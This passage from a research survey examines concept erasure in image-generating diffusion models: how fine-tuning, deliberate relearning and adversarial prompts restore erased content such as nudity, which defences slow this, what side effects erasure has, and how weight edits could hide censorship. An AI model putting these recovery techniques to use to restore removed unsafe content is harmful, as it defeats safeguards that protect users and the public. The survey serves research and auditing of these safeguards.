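Here $\alpha_t$ is close to 1 when the picture contains little noise. The erased concept is a set of directions, and erasure is perfect when the output of $W$ has no component along any of them.

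Every training step moves the weights along the gradient, the direction in which the error falls fastest. If that direction overlaps even slightly with a forgotten direction, the step also moves the weights along the forgotten direction. Suppose the forgotten direction is (1, 0) and training on harmless pictures pushes the weights along (0.1, 1). Ten such steps move the weights by 10 along (0, 1), as the user wanted, but also by 1 along the forgotten direction, where the editor wanted no change. This is avoided only if the two directions are at exact right angles, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

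The second part of the argument concerns the size of the movement. Because the error is quadratic, the best step equals the slope divided by the curvature, and the curvature along a forgotten direction is proportional to

$$\alpha_t\lambda + (1-\alpha_t)$$

where $\lambda$ measures how much the new pictures vary in that direction. At $\alpha_t = 0.9$, this comes to 1.0 for $\lambda = 1$ and 0.19 for $\lambda = 0.1$, so the same slope carries the weights about five times as far in the second case. Pictures that contain almost nothing of the concept therefore put up the least resistance to a change in the weights that once handled it.

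The model assumes a linear network, perfect erasure and no text prompt. The proof also establishes less than its summary suggests. It measures overlap by the worst-aligned fine-tuning direction, so a single direction at right angles to the forgotten ones reduces the guaranteed effect to zero. It also shows only that the weights change. If training ran to convergence on pictures that never vary in the forgotten direction, $W$ would learn to treat everything in that direction as noise and remove it, which would keep the concept out of the generated pictures. The argument makes it plausible that harmless training disturbs an erasure, but it doesn't predict that the old concept will return.

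Kim and colleagues tested this more directly by erasing nudity with one LoRA and training a second on the Pokémon pictures. When they subtracted the second LoRA from the original model, the model drew less nudity, so the Pokémon training had apparently learned to partly reverse the erasure. The timing also fits this explanation, because unsafe pictures increased within the first few hundred steps, before the cartoon style had taken hold. Ordinary fine-tuning reduces the same kind of error that was already small with the original weights. An edit such as ESD moves the weights away from those low-error values, so the quickest way to reduce the error again may be to move them partway back.

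### Relearning on purpose

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tried to restore concepts that ESD and UCE had removed from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used ten kinds of object and five painters' styles. One procedure trained the edited model on a few pictures of the erased concept, and the other reversed the direction of ESD's training target. The average recognition rates for the objects were:

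| | Original model | After erasure | Relearned from pictures | Relearned by reversing ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 47.0% | 76.7% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 58.3% | 48.8% |

Every timed run took less than seven minutes on one consumer graphics card. But the concept tested in these runs was cassette players, which a classifier recognised in only 7 percent of the original model's pictures, so there was little to restore.

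Liu and Zhang conclude that the edits suppressed the concepts without removing them. They may well be right, but these experiments can't establish it. After training on pictures, the UCE model drew recognisable chain saws 98.5 percent of the time, compared with 77.3 percent for the original model. That improvement over the original must have come from the pictures. Under the same procedure, the score for golf balls fell from 68.5 to 15.0 percent, so the averages also hide cases in which relearning lowered the score. In the reversed-ESD procedure, the notation suggests that the unerased model supplies the training target. If so, the edited model is being trained to copy a model that can still draw the concept, and its success is little evidence of what it had kept itself.

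#### The missing baseline

Like the tests that rebuild a given picture, these experiments need a comparison with a model that never learned the concept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an edited model takes 40 training steps to draw lighthouses again, while an otherwise identical model that was never trained on lighthouses takes 400 steps with the same pictures. That large gap would mean the erasure left most of the knowledge in place. If the second model takes only 45 steps, the erasure removed nearly everything, and the edited model relearned quickly because lighthouses are easy to teach.

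Further training may teach the model an erased concept afresh rather than uncover what remained of it. DreamBooth was designed to teach models things they have never seen, and four photographs were enough for the dog in *Erased but Recoverable*. A concept recovered within minutes could therefore have been completely erased. A direct test would compare the edited model with a twin trained without lighthouses, but few auditors can afford a second full training run. A cheaper test is to invent an object of similar complexity, teach it to the unedited model, and compare the number of training steps with the number needed to recover lighthouses. This comparison is rough because the model already associates lighthouses with certain surroundings and related objects, which an invented object lacks.

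The baseline also sets a realistic limit on how well erasure can stop determined users. If anyone can teach a model the illustrator's style from a few scans of her books, even perfect removal only means that these users have to do that training.

### Steady under training, open to other inputs

UCE held up best under further training in *Unstable Unlearning*, but it was the easiest of seven methods to defeat in the tests with learned words. This is because UCE redirects only the concept's name. Harmless pictures with harmless captions don't teach the model to reconnect that name, and the model still handles those captions well, so training has little error to correct. But a search for a new input can recover the concept without using the old name.

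Whether a removal survives further training depends partly, but probably not entirely, on which weights were edited. Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used a ten-stage fine-tuning sequence that starts with the concepts closest to the erased one, a design they took from *The Illusion of Unlearning* (2025). They counted a concept as having returned when a classifier recognised it in at least 30 percent of pictures and its CLIP score had nearly recovered. With ESD-u, golf balls returned after only 50 images and Van Gogh's style at stage six. With ESD-x, which edits only the cross-attention layers, golf balls returned at stage four and Van Gogh's style never did. Aladawi and colleagues point out that ordinary fine-tuning changes the same weights as ESD-u and so can reverse it directly. But when Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned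 only the cross-attention layers of UCE models, which are the layers UCE edits, recognition of the erased celebrities still averaged no more than 0.4 percent.

UCE's stability also depends on the concept. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, found that harmless fine-tuning raised the share of nude pictures from a UCE model from 16.9 to 26.8 percent. Unlike a celebrity's face, nudity doesn't depend on a name that UCE can redirect. Sometimes UCE fails to remove the concept in the first place. In the tests by Aladawi and colleagues, a classifier still recognised golf balls in 80 percent of UCE's pictures before any fine-tuning.

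A single robustness score would hide these differences. ESD-x withstands harmless training better than ESD-u but does worse against learned words. Results also depend on the relearning procedure, since relearning from pictures restored more after UCE and reversing ESD restored more after ESD. An auditor should report four results separately: the rate at release, the rate after several kinds of harmless fine-tuning, the effort of relearning the concept compared with learning a new one, and the success of searches for other inputs that produce it. Which result matters most depends on the user. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers should worry mainly about restoring the concept by accident, while a publisher of open weights also has to consider people who try to restore it deliberately.

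### Training against later training

Several defences rehearse the fine-tuning before release. The best known is Meta-Unlearning, the method that Gao and colleagues propose. At each step, the program makes a temporary copy of the edited model, trains it briefly on pictures of the erased concept, and then adjusts the real model so that this training would have worked less well. The added objective is to minimise

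$$-L(\theta_{\text{FT}};F) - \zeta\left[L(\theta_{\text{FT}};P) - L(\theta;P)\right]$$

where $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ stands for the copy's weights, $F$ for pictures of the erased concept, $P$ for pictures of related things the model should keep, and $L$ for the ordinary noise-prediction error. The first term keeps the copy bad at the erased concept. The second rewards damage to related abilities, but only in the copy. Anyone who trains the released model on nudity should find that it also gets worse at drawing people.

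The table gives the share of test pictures that showed nudity, first without Meta-Unlearning and then with it. The unedited model produced nudity in 97.2 percent of them. Both kinds of fine-tuning lasted 300 steps.

| Erasure method | At release | After harmless fine-tuning | After deliberate relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 6.3% / 0.0% | 14.8% / 4.2% | 34.5% / 26.1% |
| SDD | 1.4% / 0.0% | 18.3% / 7.7% | 54.2% / 48.6% |
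| UCE | 16.9% / 1.4% | 26.8% / 4.2% | 36.6% / 25.4% |
| RECE | 4.9% / 4.2% | 7.7% / 5.6% | 22.5% / 13.4% |

Meta-Unlearning considerably reduces accidental relearning. Part of the gain comes from better initial erasure, most obviously for UCE, but less of the removed content returns during further training as well. The defence mainly delays deliberate relearning. For a version of ESD that edits the whole network, nudity appeared in 32 percent of pictures after 50 steps of relearning without the defence, and in 2 percent with it. After 300 steps, the figures were 56 and 33 percent.

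The effect on general image quality was small and inconsistent. The FID score, which measures how far a set of pictures departs from real photographs, worsened from 17.6 to 19.2 for UCE but improved for the whole-network version of ESD. Aladawi and colleagues object that legitimate training could trigger the built-in damage as well as malicious training. Gao and colleagues show example pictures in which harmless fine-tuning caused no visible damage, but legitimate training on something close to the erased concept would be a harder test.

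Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, introduce ResAlign, which concentrates on harmless training. They argue that earlier methods make the model safe only at its current weights, and that a short walk in any direction may lead to unsafe ones. ResAlign therefore minimises

$$H(\theta) + \alpha R(\theta) + \beta\left[H(\theta_{\text{FT}}) - H(\theta)\right]$$

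where $H$ is the model's skill at the unwanted content, $R$ is the change in its other output, and the bracket is the skill it regains through fine-tuning. Suppose one edit leaves a skill of 0.1 that fine-tuning raises to 0.7, and another leaves 0.2 that rises to 0.3 (invented numbers). With $\beta = 1$ and equal side effects, the first scores 0.7 and the second 0.3, so ResAlign prefers the edit that looks worse on release day.

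Calculating how each weight affects the result of a whole training run would take far too much memory. Li and colleagues avoid this by assuming that fine-tuning stops close to where it began, at the minimum of

$$L_{\text{FT}}(\theta') + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert^2$$

where $L_{\text{FT}}$ is the fine-tuning error and $\gamma$ sets how far the weights may stray. With this shortcut, the program needs only the end point of the run and can ignore the path. It also varies the datasets and training methods it rehearses, so that the protection doesn't depend on one of them.

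*Erased but Recoverable*, which presents a competing method, reports comparable figures for ResAlign. After ResAlign erased guns, 4 percent of pictures showed one at release, 8 percent after DreamBooth and 4 percent after a LoRA. Two other fine-tuning methods raised the share to 14 and 12 percent. With UCE, an edit that takes seven seconds, the share rose from 8 to 10 percent after either DreamBooth or a LoRA, so ResAlign's advantage on this concept was slight. Adversarial prompts succeeded against ResAlign in 36 percent of cases at release and 56 percent after DreamBooth.

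The competing method, SHACE, works on attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer. It finds the 30 heads that fine-tuning changes least and leaves them alone during the erasure, so that the edit doesn't rely on parts that later training tends to restore. After DreamBooth, guns appeared in 6 percent of pictures, compared with 34 percent when the same erasure could change every head. But the figure was 4 percent when the erasure left alone either 30 random heads or the 30 least stable ones. For plain prompts, restricting the edit seems to matter more than which heads are left alone. Leaving the stable heads alone did help against adversarial prompts, which succeeded in 16 percent of cases, compared with 42 percent when random heads were left alone.

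Aladawi and colleagues offer a faster defence, which takes about six minutes on an already edited model, compared with about two hours for Meta-Unlearning. It continues the training for 100 steps but blocks any change along directions that visually similar concepts use. For golf balls, pearls and eggs worked better as the similar concepts than tennis balls and footballs did, and they delayed the return of golf balls from stage one to stage four. Van Gogh's style no longer counted as returning after ESD-u, although its peak of 28.6 percent was just below the threshold of 30. Their claim that later fine-tuning "cannot undo" the erasure doesn't follow from the method, which restricts changes only during its own 100 steps.

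Kim and colleagues suggest a simpler method for a company that fine-tunes models on its own computers. The company stores the erasure as a separate LoRA, removes it before fine-tuning, and adds it back afterwards. Because the LoRA is absent during fine-tuning, the new training can't learn to reverse it. With open weights, users would have to choose to add it back themselves.

None of this makes removal permanent. *Erased but Recoverable* acknowledges that existing weight edits, including its own, are not guaranteed in general to survive training on the erased concept itself. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) also reverses erasures made by leading fine-tuning methods and proposes a defence that relies on memorisation.

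### Leaving the concept out of the training data

A developer can avoid residual knowledge by never teaching the model the concept. *SafeText* (2025) calls retraining on harmless images alone the most straightforward way to align the image-generating part of a model. If the filtering is complete, later fine-tuning on harmless data cannot revive the concept, because the model never learned it. The relearning experiments lack an otherwise identical model trained this way. A developer who built one could compare it with the edited model to measure how much the edits remove.

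Excluding a concept from the training data does not stop someone from deliberately training the model on it later. Pan, Gao and colleagues warn in *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning* that malicious fine-tuning can defeat data cleaning as well as erasure. Filters also miss some pictures. Apart from side effects on related content, the main drawback of exclusion is that the developer has to know what to leave out before an expensive training run, and each later request would require another run.

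The publisher can edit the illustrator's style out of its current model within minutes, then fine-tune copies of the edited model on other illustrators' work to check whether her style returns. For the next model, it can remove her pictures from the training data, which takes little more than searching the captions and checking for unlabelled copies.

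## What else an erasure changes

An edit that removes the illustrator's style can also change how the model imitates her contemporaries' styles, and sometimes which people appear in unrelated pictures.

### Why neighbouring concepts move too

Closed-form edits show the reason most clearly. Take UCE with one erased embedding $e$ and no preserve set, and let $d$ be the change the editor wants in the output for $e$. The output for any other embedding $c$ then changes by approximately

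$$\Delta W c \approx d\,\frac{e^Tc}{\lVert e\rVert^2}$$

If $e$ and $c$ have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.6, $c$ gets 60 percent of the change meant for $e$. Only an embedding at right angles to $e$ is unaffected.

The editor can protect $c$ from changing, but the edit can then use only the part of $e$ that $c$ lacks. This makes the weight change 1.25 times as large at a similarity of 0.6, and 3.2 times as large at 0.95. The larger change affects neighbours that were not listed for protection, like "bell tower" in the two-dimensional lighthouse example.

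Real concepts overlap a lot. Chatthee and colleagues compared the keys and values that Stable Diffusion 1.4 produces for different concepts. For 600 classes of object, the average similarity to a randomly chosen class was 0.49, not far below the 0.57 for a related, more general term. Keys and values are the outputs of the layers, whereas the formula uses the embeddings that go in, and some of the overlap is probably common to almost every prompt. Even so, an edit will probably affect more than its target.

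Small shifts often leave a picture recognisable, though. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* reports tests with 25 classes in five groups and 500 pictures per class. Erasing the English springer, a breed of spaniel, damaged the other four dog breeds but almost none of the other classes. The exceptions were the oboe and the bell cote (a small turret for a church bell), which the original model drew recognisably only about 60 percent of the time. These two got worse whichever concept the researchers erased, presumably because the model could barely draw them to begin with. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the two classes affected this way were the bell cote and the projector.

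Erasing one concept could also damage a second more than erasing the second damaged the first. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't predict this asymmetry by itself.

### The Side Effect Evaluation benchmark

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark built from 79 everyday objects. Each prompt names one object and can also specify its size, colour and material. Each attribute has three options or can be left out, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 in total.

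They generated four pictures per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and with versions of it edited by six methods. Earlier sections covered five of these methods, and the sixth, SPM, trains a small adapter for each concept. Under the benchmark, erasing "car" should remove every kind of car and leave everything else unchanged. The preserve set is everything else, whether or not the method was told to protect it.

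These are the average results with CLIP as the judge:

| Method | Erased object still appears | Other concepts still appear | Attribute appears on the other object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 92.2% | 35.0% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% | 52.1% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% | 57.3% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% | 60.0% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% | 58.9% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% | 60.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% | 61.1% |

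Results from three other automated judges were similar. Across all four judges, the erased object still appeared in 23 to 35 percent of pictures, and accuracy on other concepts fell to between 53 and 68 percent. SPM did worst in all three columns, so a method that erases a concept less thoroughly doesn't necessarily preserve other concepts better.

#### Erasing "vehicle" leaves "car"

After each method had erased "vehicle", prompts for particular vehicles, such as "car" or "red car", still produced a vehicle in 92 to 95 percent of pictures, compared with 96 percent before the edit. In seven of eleven categories, the rate stayed above 80 percent for every method (the paper's text gives eight, but its table supports seven). The rates were lowest for kitchen and indoor objects, at 57 to 66 percent.

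Whether this is a failure depends on what the editor asked for. Giving UCE the single word "vehicle" redirects only that word, since "car" has its own embedding. An editor who also wants to remove the subclasses can list them, along with common descriptions of them. Saha and colleagues found that erasing an object's variants one after another removed it more thoroughly than erasing them all at once. They measured only how well the target was removed in that comparison, and damage to other concepts probably grows with each added step.

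#### Erasing "red car" harms "red bus"

In one of the benchmark's examples, a model could no longer draw a red bus properly after "red car" was erased. After "blue couch" was erased, the edited models failed to draw a blue chair. On average, the more similar a concept was to the target, the less often it survived.

An erasure can therefore be too narrow and too broad at once. It can miss a red car if the prompt describes it in different words from the target's, and it can damage a red bus because that prompt shares most of the target's words.

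#### The attribute moves to another object

The third test used prompts that name two objects and give an attribute only to the erased one. In one example, the researchers erased "bench" and asked for a wooden bench and a bird. The bench was gone, but the bird was made of wood. The attention maps showed that "wooden" now acted on the part of the image containing the bird.

The softmax is a likely explanation. Suppose that at one patch "bench" has a score of 2, while "wooden" and "bird" each have a score of 1. "Wooden" then gets a weight of 0.21. If the edit lowers the score for "bench" to 0, the weight for "wooden" doubles to 0.42, although nobody edited that word.

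The unedited model already misplaced attributes in 35 percent of pictures, so the edits added 17 to 26 percentage points. Size was misplaced most often, in 67 to 76 percent of pictures for the four methods with separate figures, but the unedited model already misplaced it in 55 percent. Errors in colour increased most on average, from 20 percent to between 46 and 50 percent.

Changes in size are also the least convincing evidence of leakage. When the couch disappears from "a large couch and a donut", the donut may fill more of the picture just because it has more room. Pictures in which the unedited model happened to leave out the couch would be a useful control.

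#### How far to trust the judges

Agreement among four automated judges shows that the results are consistent, but the judges could share the same mistakes. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025), a benchmark of 206 concepts, compared three such programs with human labels. The score measured how much a program's list of objects in a picture overlapped with a person's, with 1 as perfect agreement. CLIP scored 0.97 on pictures from the original model and 0.51 on pictures from edited models. The best of the three programs fell from 0.97 to 0.68. Part of the drop may come from harder prompts, since only the edited models' prompts included indirect descriptions.

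An example with invented error rates shows how this could affect the Side Effect Evaluation figures. Suppose a judge recognises 95 percent of real objects and reports an object in 10 percent of pictures without one. A measured survival rate of 30 percent would then mean a true rate of about 24 percent, while a measured preservation rate of 67 percent would be almost exactly right. False alarms can therefore exaggerate how often erased objects survive, but they can't explain the loss of other concepts. Missed detections could explain that loss if the judges fail to recognise odd-looking buses, for example. People should check a sample of pictures from both models.

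EMMA also gives a much milder picture of the damage to objects. It asks for the other concepts by name, without added attributes, and reports how often a classifier recognises them:

| Method | Random other objects | Similar objects | Random other styles | Similar styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 94.5% | 67.5% | 68.7% |
| UCE | 93.4% | 86.0% | 39.7% | 30.2% |
| MACE | 91.6% | 79.4% | 62.4% | 58.1% |
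| ESD | 87.8% | 74.6% | 31.3% | 20.0% |

UCE hardly affected unrelated objects here, but in the Side Effect Evaluation benchmark its accuracy on other concepts fell by 25 points. The prompts probably explain much of the gap, because five-sixths of the benchmark's prompts have two or three attributes. The benchmark's figures are best read as results on demanding prompts, and a simple prompt, such as one that asks only for a banana, is still likely to work.

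The results for styles are more worrying for the illustrator's publisher. With most methods, a model that had Monet's style erased also failed to reproduce the style of Camille Pissarro, a fellow Impressionist. UCE and ESD also badly degraded randomly chosen styles, so the damage isn't always limited to similar ones.

Saha and colleagues repeated their tests with four of the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, and the averages differed from those for 1.4 by about one percentage point. This is surprisingly close for models with different text encoders, and a replication by another team would be valuable.

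### Choosing what to protect and what to test

In the Side Effect Evaluation, four methods for erasing cups reduced recognition of cups from 92 percent to about 8 to 10 percent. They also reduced recognition of wine glasses from 91 percent to between 41 and 48 percent.

The editor first has to decide where the concept ends. Mugs and teacups probably belong on the erase list, and wine glasses don't.

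The choice of anchor, the concept to which the erased one is redirected, also affects how much other concepts are damaged. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* compares seven anchors for each of several targets. Redirecting a concept to a synonym did little damage but also erased little. Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as the empty prompt. A closely related concept that wasn't a synonym, such as a Clumber spaniel for an English springer, preserved the other concepts best in all five groups. For "cup", "bowl" would be a reasonable choice. This advice doesn't suit the illustrator, because redirecting her name to a living colleague's style would make the model imitate that colleague instead.

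The preserve set should then include "bowl", "wine glass", "bottle" and "jug", along with things that often appear beside cups, such as coffee and saucers. Because the damage is asymmetric, a list based on similarity alone will miss some neighbours. A better guide is a trial edit, after which the editor can generate pictures for a few hundred common nouns with the original and edited models, using the same starting noise, and rank the nouns by how much their pictures changed. The editor then adds a random half of the worst-affected nouns to the preserve set and keeps the other half for testing.

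That test should also cover:

- concepts the original model draws only some of the time, since these are the most fragile;
- the parent category, "tableware";
- phrases that share the word but not the meaning, such as "cupcake" and "World Cup";
- pairs with an attribute, such as "a red cup and a bowl".

With 200 pictures of each concept from each model, a loss as large as the one for wine glasses would be obvious, but a drop from 91 to 86 percent could be chance. The editor needs more pictures to rule out small losses.

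### What newer methods improve

Erasing many concepts from one category can damage a model's ability to generate the category itself. In their concept-hierarchy paper, Tu and colleagues found that models edited with several methods could no longer produce coherent pictures for "person" or "bird" after 30 concepts in that category were erased. Their own method, SuPLoRA, groups the target concepts under a parent concept and trains one LoRA per group.

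SuPLoRA trains only the matrix $B$ in a LoRA's weight change, $\Delta W = BA$. It fixes $A$ in advance so that $Ah = 0$ for the main directions $h$ in the parent's embeddings. The product $BAh$ is then zero for any $B$, so the LoRA has no effect on those directions. This protection may no longer be exact after the final step, which merges the groups into one matrix by minimising a total error.

In their main test, Tu and colleagues removed 30 objects, 30 celebrities and four sexual concepts at once from Stable Diffusion 1.4. After erasure with their method, classifiers still recognised 65 percent of the pictures of other objects, compared with 51 percent for MACE and 48 percent for UCE. For pictures of other celebrities, the figures were 83 percent for their method, 79 percent for MACE and 74 percent for UCE.

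Their ablation test shows that most of the improvement came from restricting what the LoRA could learn. With an ordinary LoRA, the score for how well pictures matched the parent concept was 25.19. Fixing $A$ at random values raised it to 26.08, and choosing its directions to protect the parent raised it only slightly further, to 26.21.

Chatthee and colleagues tested their attention-anchoring method on neighbouring concepts not used in the edit, including 50 other celebrities and 50 other styles. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it gave the best combinations of erasure and preservation for celebrities, styles, and characters and products, and about matched DUO for nudity. They measured preservation with CMMD, which compares a whole set of pictures with the original model's set, so a good score doesn't guarantee that every neighbouring concept was preserved.

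The new method did less damage than STEREO, with a CMMD of 1.4 against 139 (lower is better), but it was easier to defeat. Adversarial prompts recovered nudity in 83 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for STEREO.

Chatthee and colleagues also tested erasure on FLUX.1 with Barack Obama, Van Gogh and Mickey Mouse. ESD erased all three but drastically changed Donald Duck. UCE failed to erase Mickey Mouse. The new method was better at both erasing the targets and preserving other concepts, and it had the lowest CMMD, 240, compared with 268 for UCE and 1,512 for ESD. This shows that the idea can work on a transformer, but three concepts are too few to estimate how often it does.

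### Who appears in the pictures

The best-documented demographic side effect came from removing training data. Before releasing the image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022, OpenAI filtered violent and sexual pictures out of the model's training data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* compares two versions of an earlier model, GLIDE, that differed only in whether their training data was filtered. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version generated more men than women, and the filtered version generated almost only men.

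OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that the filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14 percent and of "man" by 6 percent. The company suspected two causes: the original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and the filters themselves may have been biased. The filters were deliberately broad. They removed about 5 percent of all the data, and most of what they removed didn't violate OpenAI's rules.

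To correct the imbalance, OpenAI trained a simple classifier to guess whether an image $x$ came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. Each remaining image then counted in training with the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives an image an 80 percent chance of coming from the unfiltered data, the image gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. Images similar to those the filter removed therefore count more, which makes up for the missing ones. With these weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were each within about 1 percent of their original values, and the model's pictures became much more like those of the model trained on unfiltered data. The method restores the original proportions, including any bias in them.

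For the next model, OpenAI relaxed the broad filters and added narrower ones for the most important categories. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that this reduced the bias against showing women. People in the new model's pictures tended by default to look white, female and young, but too much else had changed between the models to attribute this to the filters.

Editing the weights could have similar effects, especially when the target is nudity. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) criticises SalUn, which learns from unsafe pictures, for linking the entire human body with nudity. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) treats pictures with no recognisable person as a separate kind of failure. If the original model sexualises women more often than men, such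 an edit could remove women more often too, but these overall failure rates wouldn't show this.

Direct measurements are rare. Wei and colleagues list nineteen other papers on erasure methods and benchmarks, and only the one on UCE measured effects on gender and ethnicity. They made their own measurement by generating pictures for a neutral prompt, such as "a person walking down a street while holding an umbrella", and for the same prompt with "man" or "woman". The gender score is the average of

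$$\text{sim}(\text{neutral},\text{man}) - \text{sim}(\text{neutral},\text{woman})$$

where "sim" is the similarity between two pictures according to CLIP. A positive score means that the neutral pictures look more like the pictures of men. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.005, and ESD scored between 0.007 and 0.014, depending on what kind of concept it had erased. UCE and MACE moved the score up in some cases and down in others.

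The paper's evidence does not fully support its conclusion that ESD consistently worsens both gender and ethnic bias. ESD's ethnicity scores stayed the same or fell, and a lower score would mean less bias. On a second measure of similarity, its gender score hardly changed. The differences are also tiny, and the gender test used only 15 sets of prompts with ten pictures per prompt. In one example, neutral pictures of two people riding an elephant looked more like the pictures of men after ESD erased "cat". An auditor should therefore check pictures of people even when the erased concept has nothing to do with them.

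Counts of who appears in the pictures would be easier to interpret than a similarity score. An auditor can give both models the same neutral prompts and have people label the pictures without knowing which model made them. If about half of the people shown are women, 250 pictures per model give an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of about 13 percentage points. Detecting a three-point shift with the same probability takes more than 4,000 pictures per model.

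## Removing content that people need, and detecting it

Redirecting the illustrator's name takes a few seconds of computing. A publisher could just as quickly remove something that other people need to see.

Content is safety-relevant if its absence can get somebody hurt or deceive people about something important. A factory manual with a decorative triangle in place of a hazard sign could cause an accident. A nursing student who learns from a wrong picture of a heart may make a mistake with a patient, and a first-aid course needs realistic pictures of burns. Teachers and cartoonists use generated pictures of protests and atrocities to discuss real events, although these pictures aren't records of the events. An edited model used to restore a damaged photograph of a protest could also leave out a banner. If a model can no longer draw the visible label that marks a picture as AI-made, its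 pictures are easier to pass off as photographs.

A picture of a wound can be gore or teaching material depending on the prompt, so erasing wounds from a model removes both. An edit can also remove needed content by accident, as when erasing cups from a model damaged its images of wine glasses.

People want generated pictures in medicine because, as *Image Generation of Common Dermatological Diagnoses by Artificial Intelligence* explains, photographs of patients aren't always available and raise privacy concerns, and pictures of skin conditions on darker skin have long been scarce. But the generated pictures have often been poor. *Artificial intelligence in biomedical visualization and education*, a review, describes a test of 110 pictures of normal and malformed hearts from DALL·E 3, of which about 81 percent were anatomically wrong or invented. Newer models are probably better, but where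 errors are this common, a user who gets a wrong picture of a heart has no reason to suspect that somebody edited the model.

There seem to be no published tests of erasing hazard signs, injuries in first-aid images or AI labels. Concern about them is inferred from how the methods work on other objects.

### Refusals and silent substitutes

When a service refuses a prompt, the user knows that it is withholding something and can complain or look elsewhere. After a weight edit, the model still draws a picture and shows no message. If the edit redirected "lighthouse" to "building", the user gets a decent building. Anyone who knows what a lighthouse looks like will notice, but someone who wanted to find out won't.

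A service can also make its blocking notice less specific over time. When the Chinese company Baidu released a demo of its image generator ERNIE-ViLG in 2022, certain prompts produced the message "Sensitive words found. Please enter again". MIT Technology Review's *There's no Tiananmen Square in the new Chinese image-making AI* reports that by 12 September the service told users only that the content didn't meet "relevant rules". Users could still tell that the service had blocked their request, but not that a sensitive word was the reason.

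According to The Insider, Kandinsky 2.1, an image generator from the Russian bank Sber, drew Vladimir Putin naked on request until 26 April 2023. That day it began returning a Russian flag instead, and about 20 minutes later it switched to flower meadows. This is a documented case of an image generator silently substituting content, but it was probably not a weight edit. The substitution depended on one word in the prompt, which suggests a prompt filter. It was also easy to notice, since users who asked for Putin got a picture without him.

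A weight edit can be much less obvious, because the editor chooses the replacement. Chatthee and colleagues note that an editor could redirect "Barack Obama" to "person", "African American" or "U.S. president", depending on how general the result should be. The closely related replacement that a careful editor picks to limit damage may also be the one users are least likely to notice.

Image search offers a precedent for changes that users can't see. In 2023, leaked source code confirmed that the Russian search engine Yandex sometimes edited people's image queries without telling them. Meduza's *A window into Yandex's censorship* (2023) explains that Yandex was keeping pictures of Putin and the pro-war Z symbol out of contexts that might embarrass the authorities.

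### How strong the evidence is

Experiments have shown that the editing methods can be applied to any target. In one test, ESD removed the crosses from images of churches, which shows how subtle a removal of religious symbols could be, although the researchers used churches only as an ordinary test object.

Political blocking in image generators is also well documented, but the documented cases use means other than model editing. Baidu's ERNIE-ViLG blocked Tiananmen Square, the word "revolution", and the names of Xi Jinping, Mao Zedong and Baidu's founder, Robin Li. It allowed "government" but not "British government". Baidu hadn't published an explanation of its moderation policy and declined to comment.

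In *Generic visuality of war?* (2025), Makhortykh and Bareikytė audited Kandinsky and the American generator Midjourney in March 2024. They asked for photographs of 41 Ukrainian cities under attack, occupied or liberated, with either Russia or NATO as the party responsible. They had also planned to test Ukraine in that role, but Kandinsky refused any prompt containing the word "Ukraine". It blocked 49 percent of the remaining prompts, including every one about a Russian attack, but drew some of the fictional NATO attacks. The blocking was inconsistent, since it also stopped some prompts about "liberation" by Russia, which fit the official Russian line.

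Midjourney generated images for every prompt. The war had destroyed cities such as Mariupol and Popasna, but when the researchers asked for pictures of them under Russian occupation, the model mostly produced attractive, intact places with Orthodox churches. There is no sign that anybody edited the model to do this. The training pictures and the wording of the prompts could explain it, so an auditor can't treat the lack of visible destruction as proof of censorship.

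Uneven refusals also occur outside Chinese and Russian companies. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) reports how often OpenAI's DALL·E 3 refused political prompts, counting a prompt as refused only if it failed on every attempt, up to 25. The rate was 72 percent for prompts in Simplified Chinese about China, 66 percent for Taiwan, 52 percent for Ukraine and 50 percent for Russia, but under 17 percent for English-speaking countries. Google's Imagen 3 refused none. OpenAI's reasons aren't clear from these figures and may have been ordinary caution about politics.

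There seems to be no publicly documented case of anyone censoring an image generator by editing its weights. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a good edit is hard to notice and outsiders can't inspect the weights of a hosted model. But such cases are probably rare anyway, because a company that runs its own service can add a filter and change it the same afternoon, as Sber did. A weight edit is more attractive when the censorship has to stay with downloaded copies or when the publisher wants to hide it.

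The closest known case involves DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that generates text rather than images. Researchers found that its political censorship is in its weights as well as in its developer's online service. Downloaded models can therefore carry political censorship, but the finding doesn't show that anybody used concept erasure to put it there.

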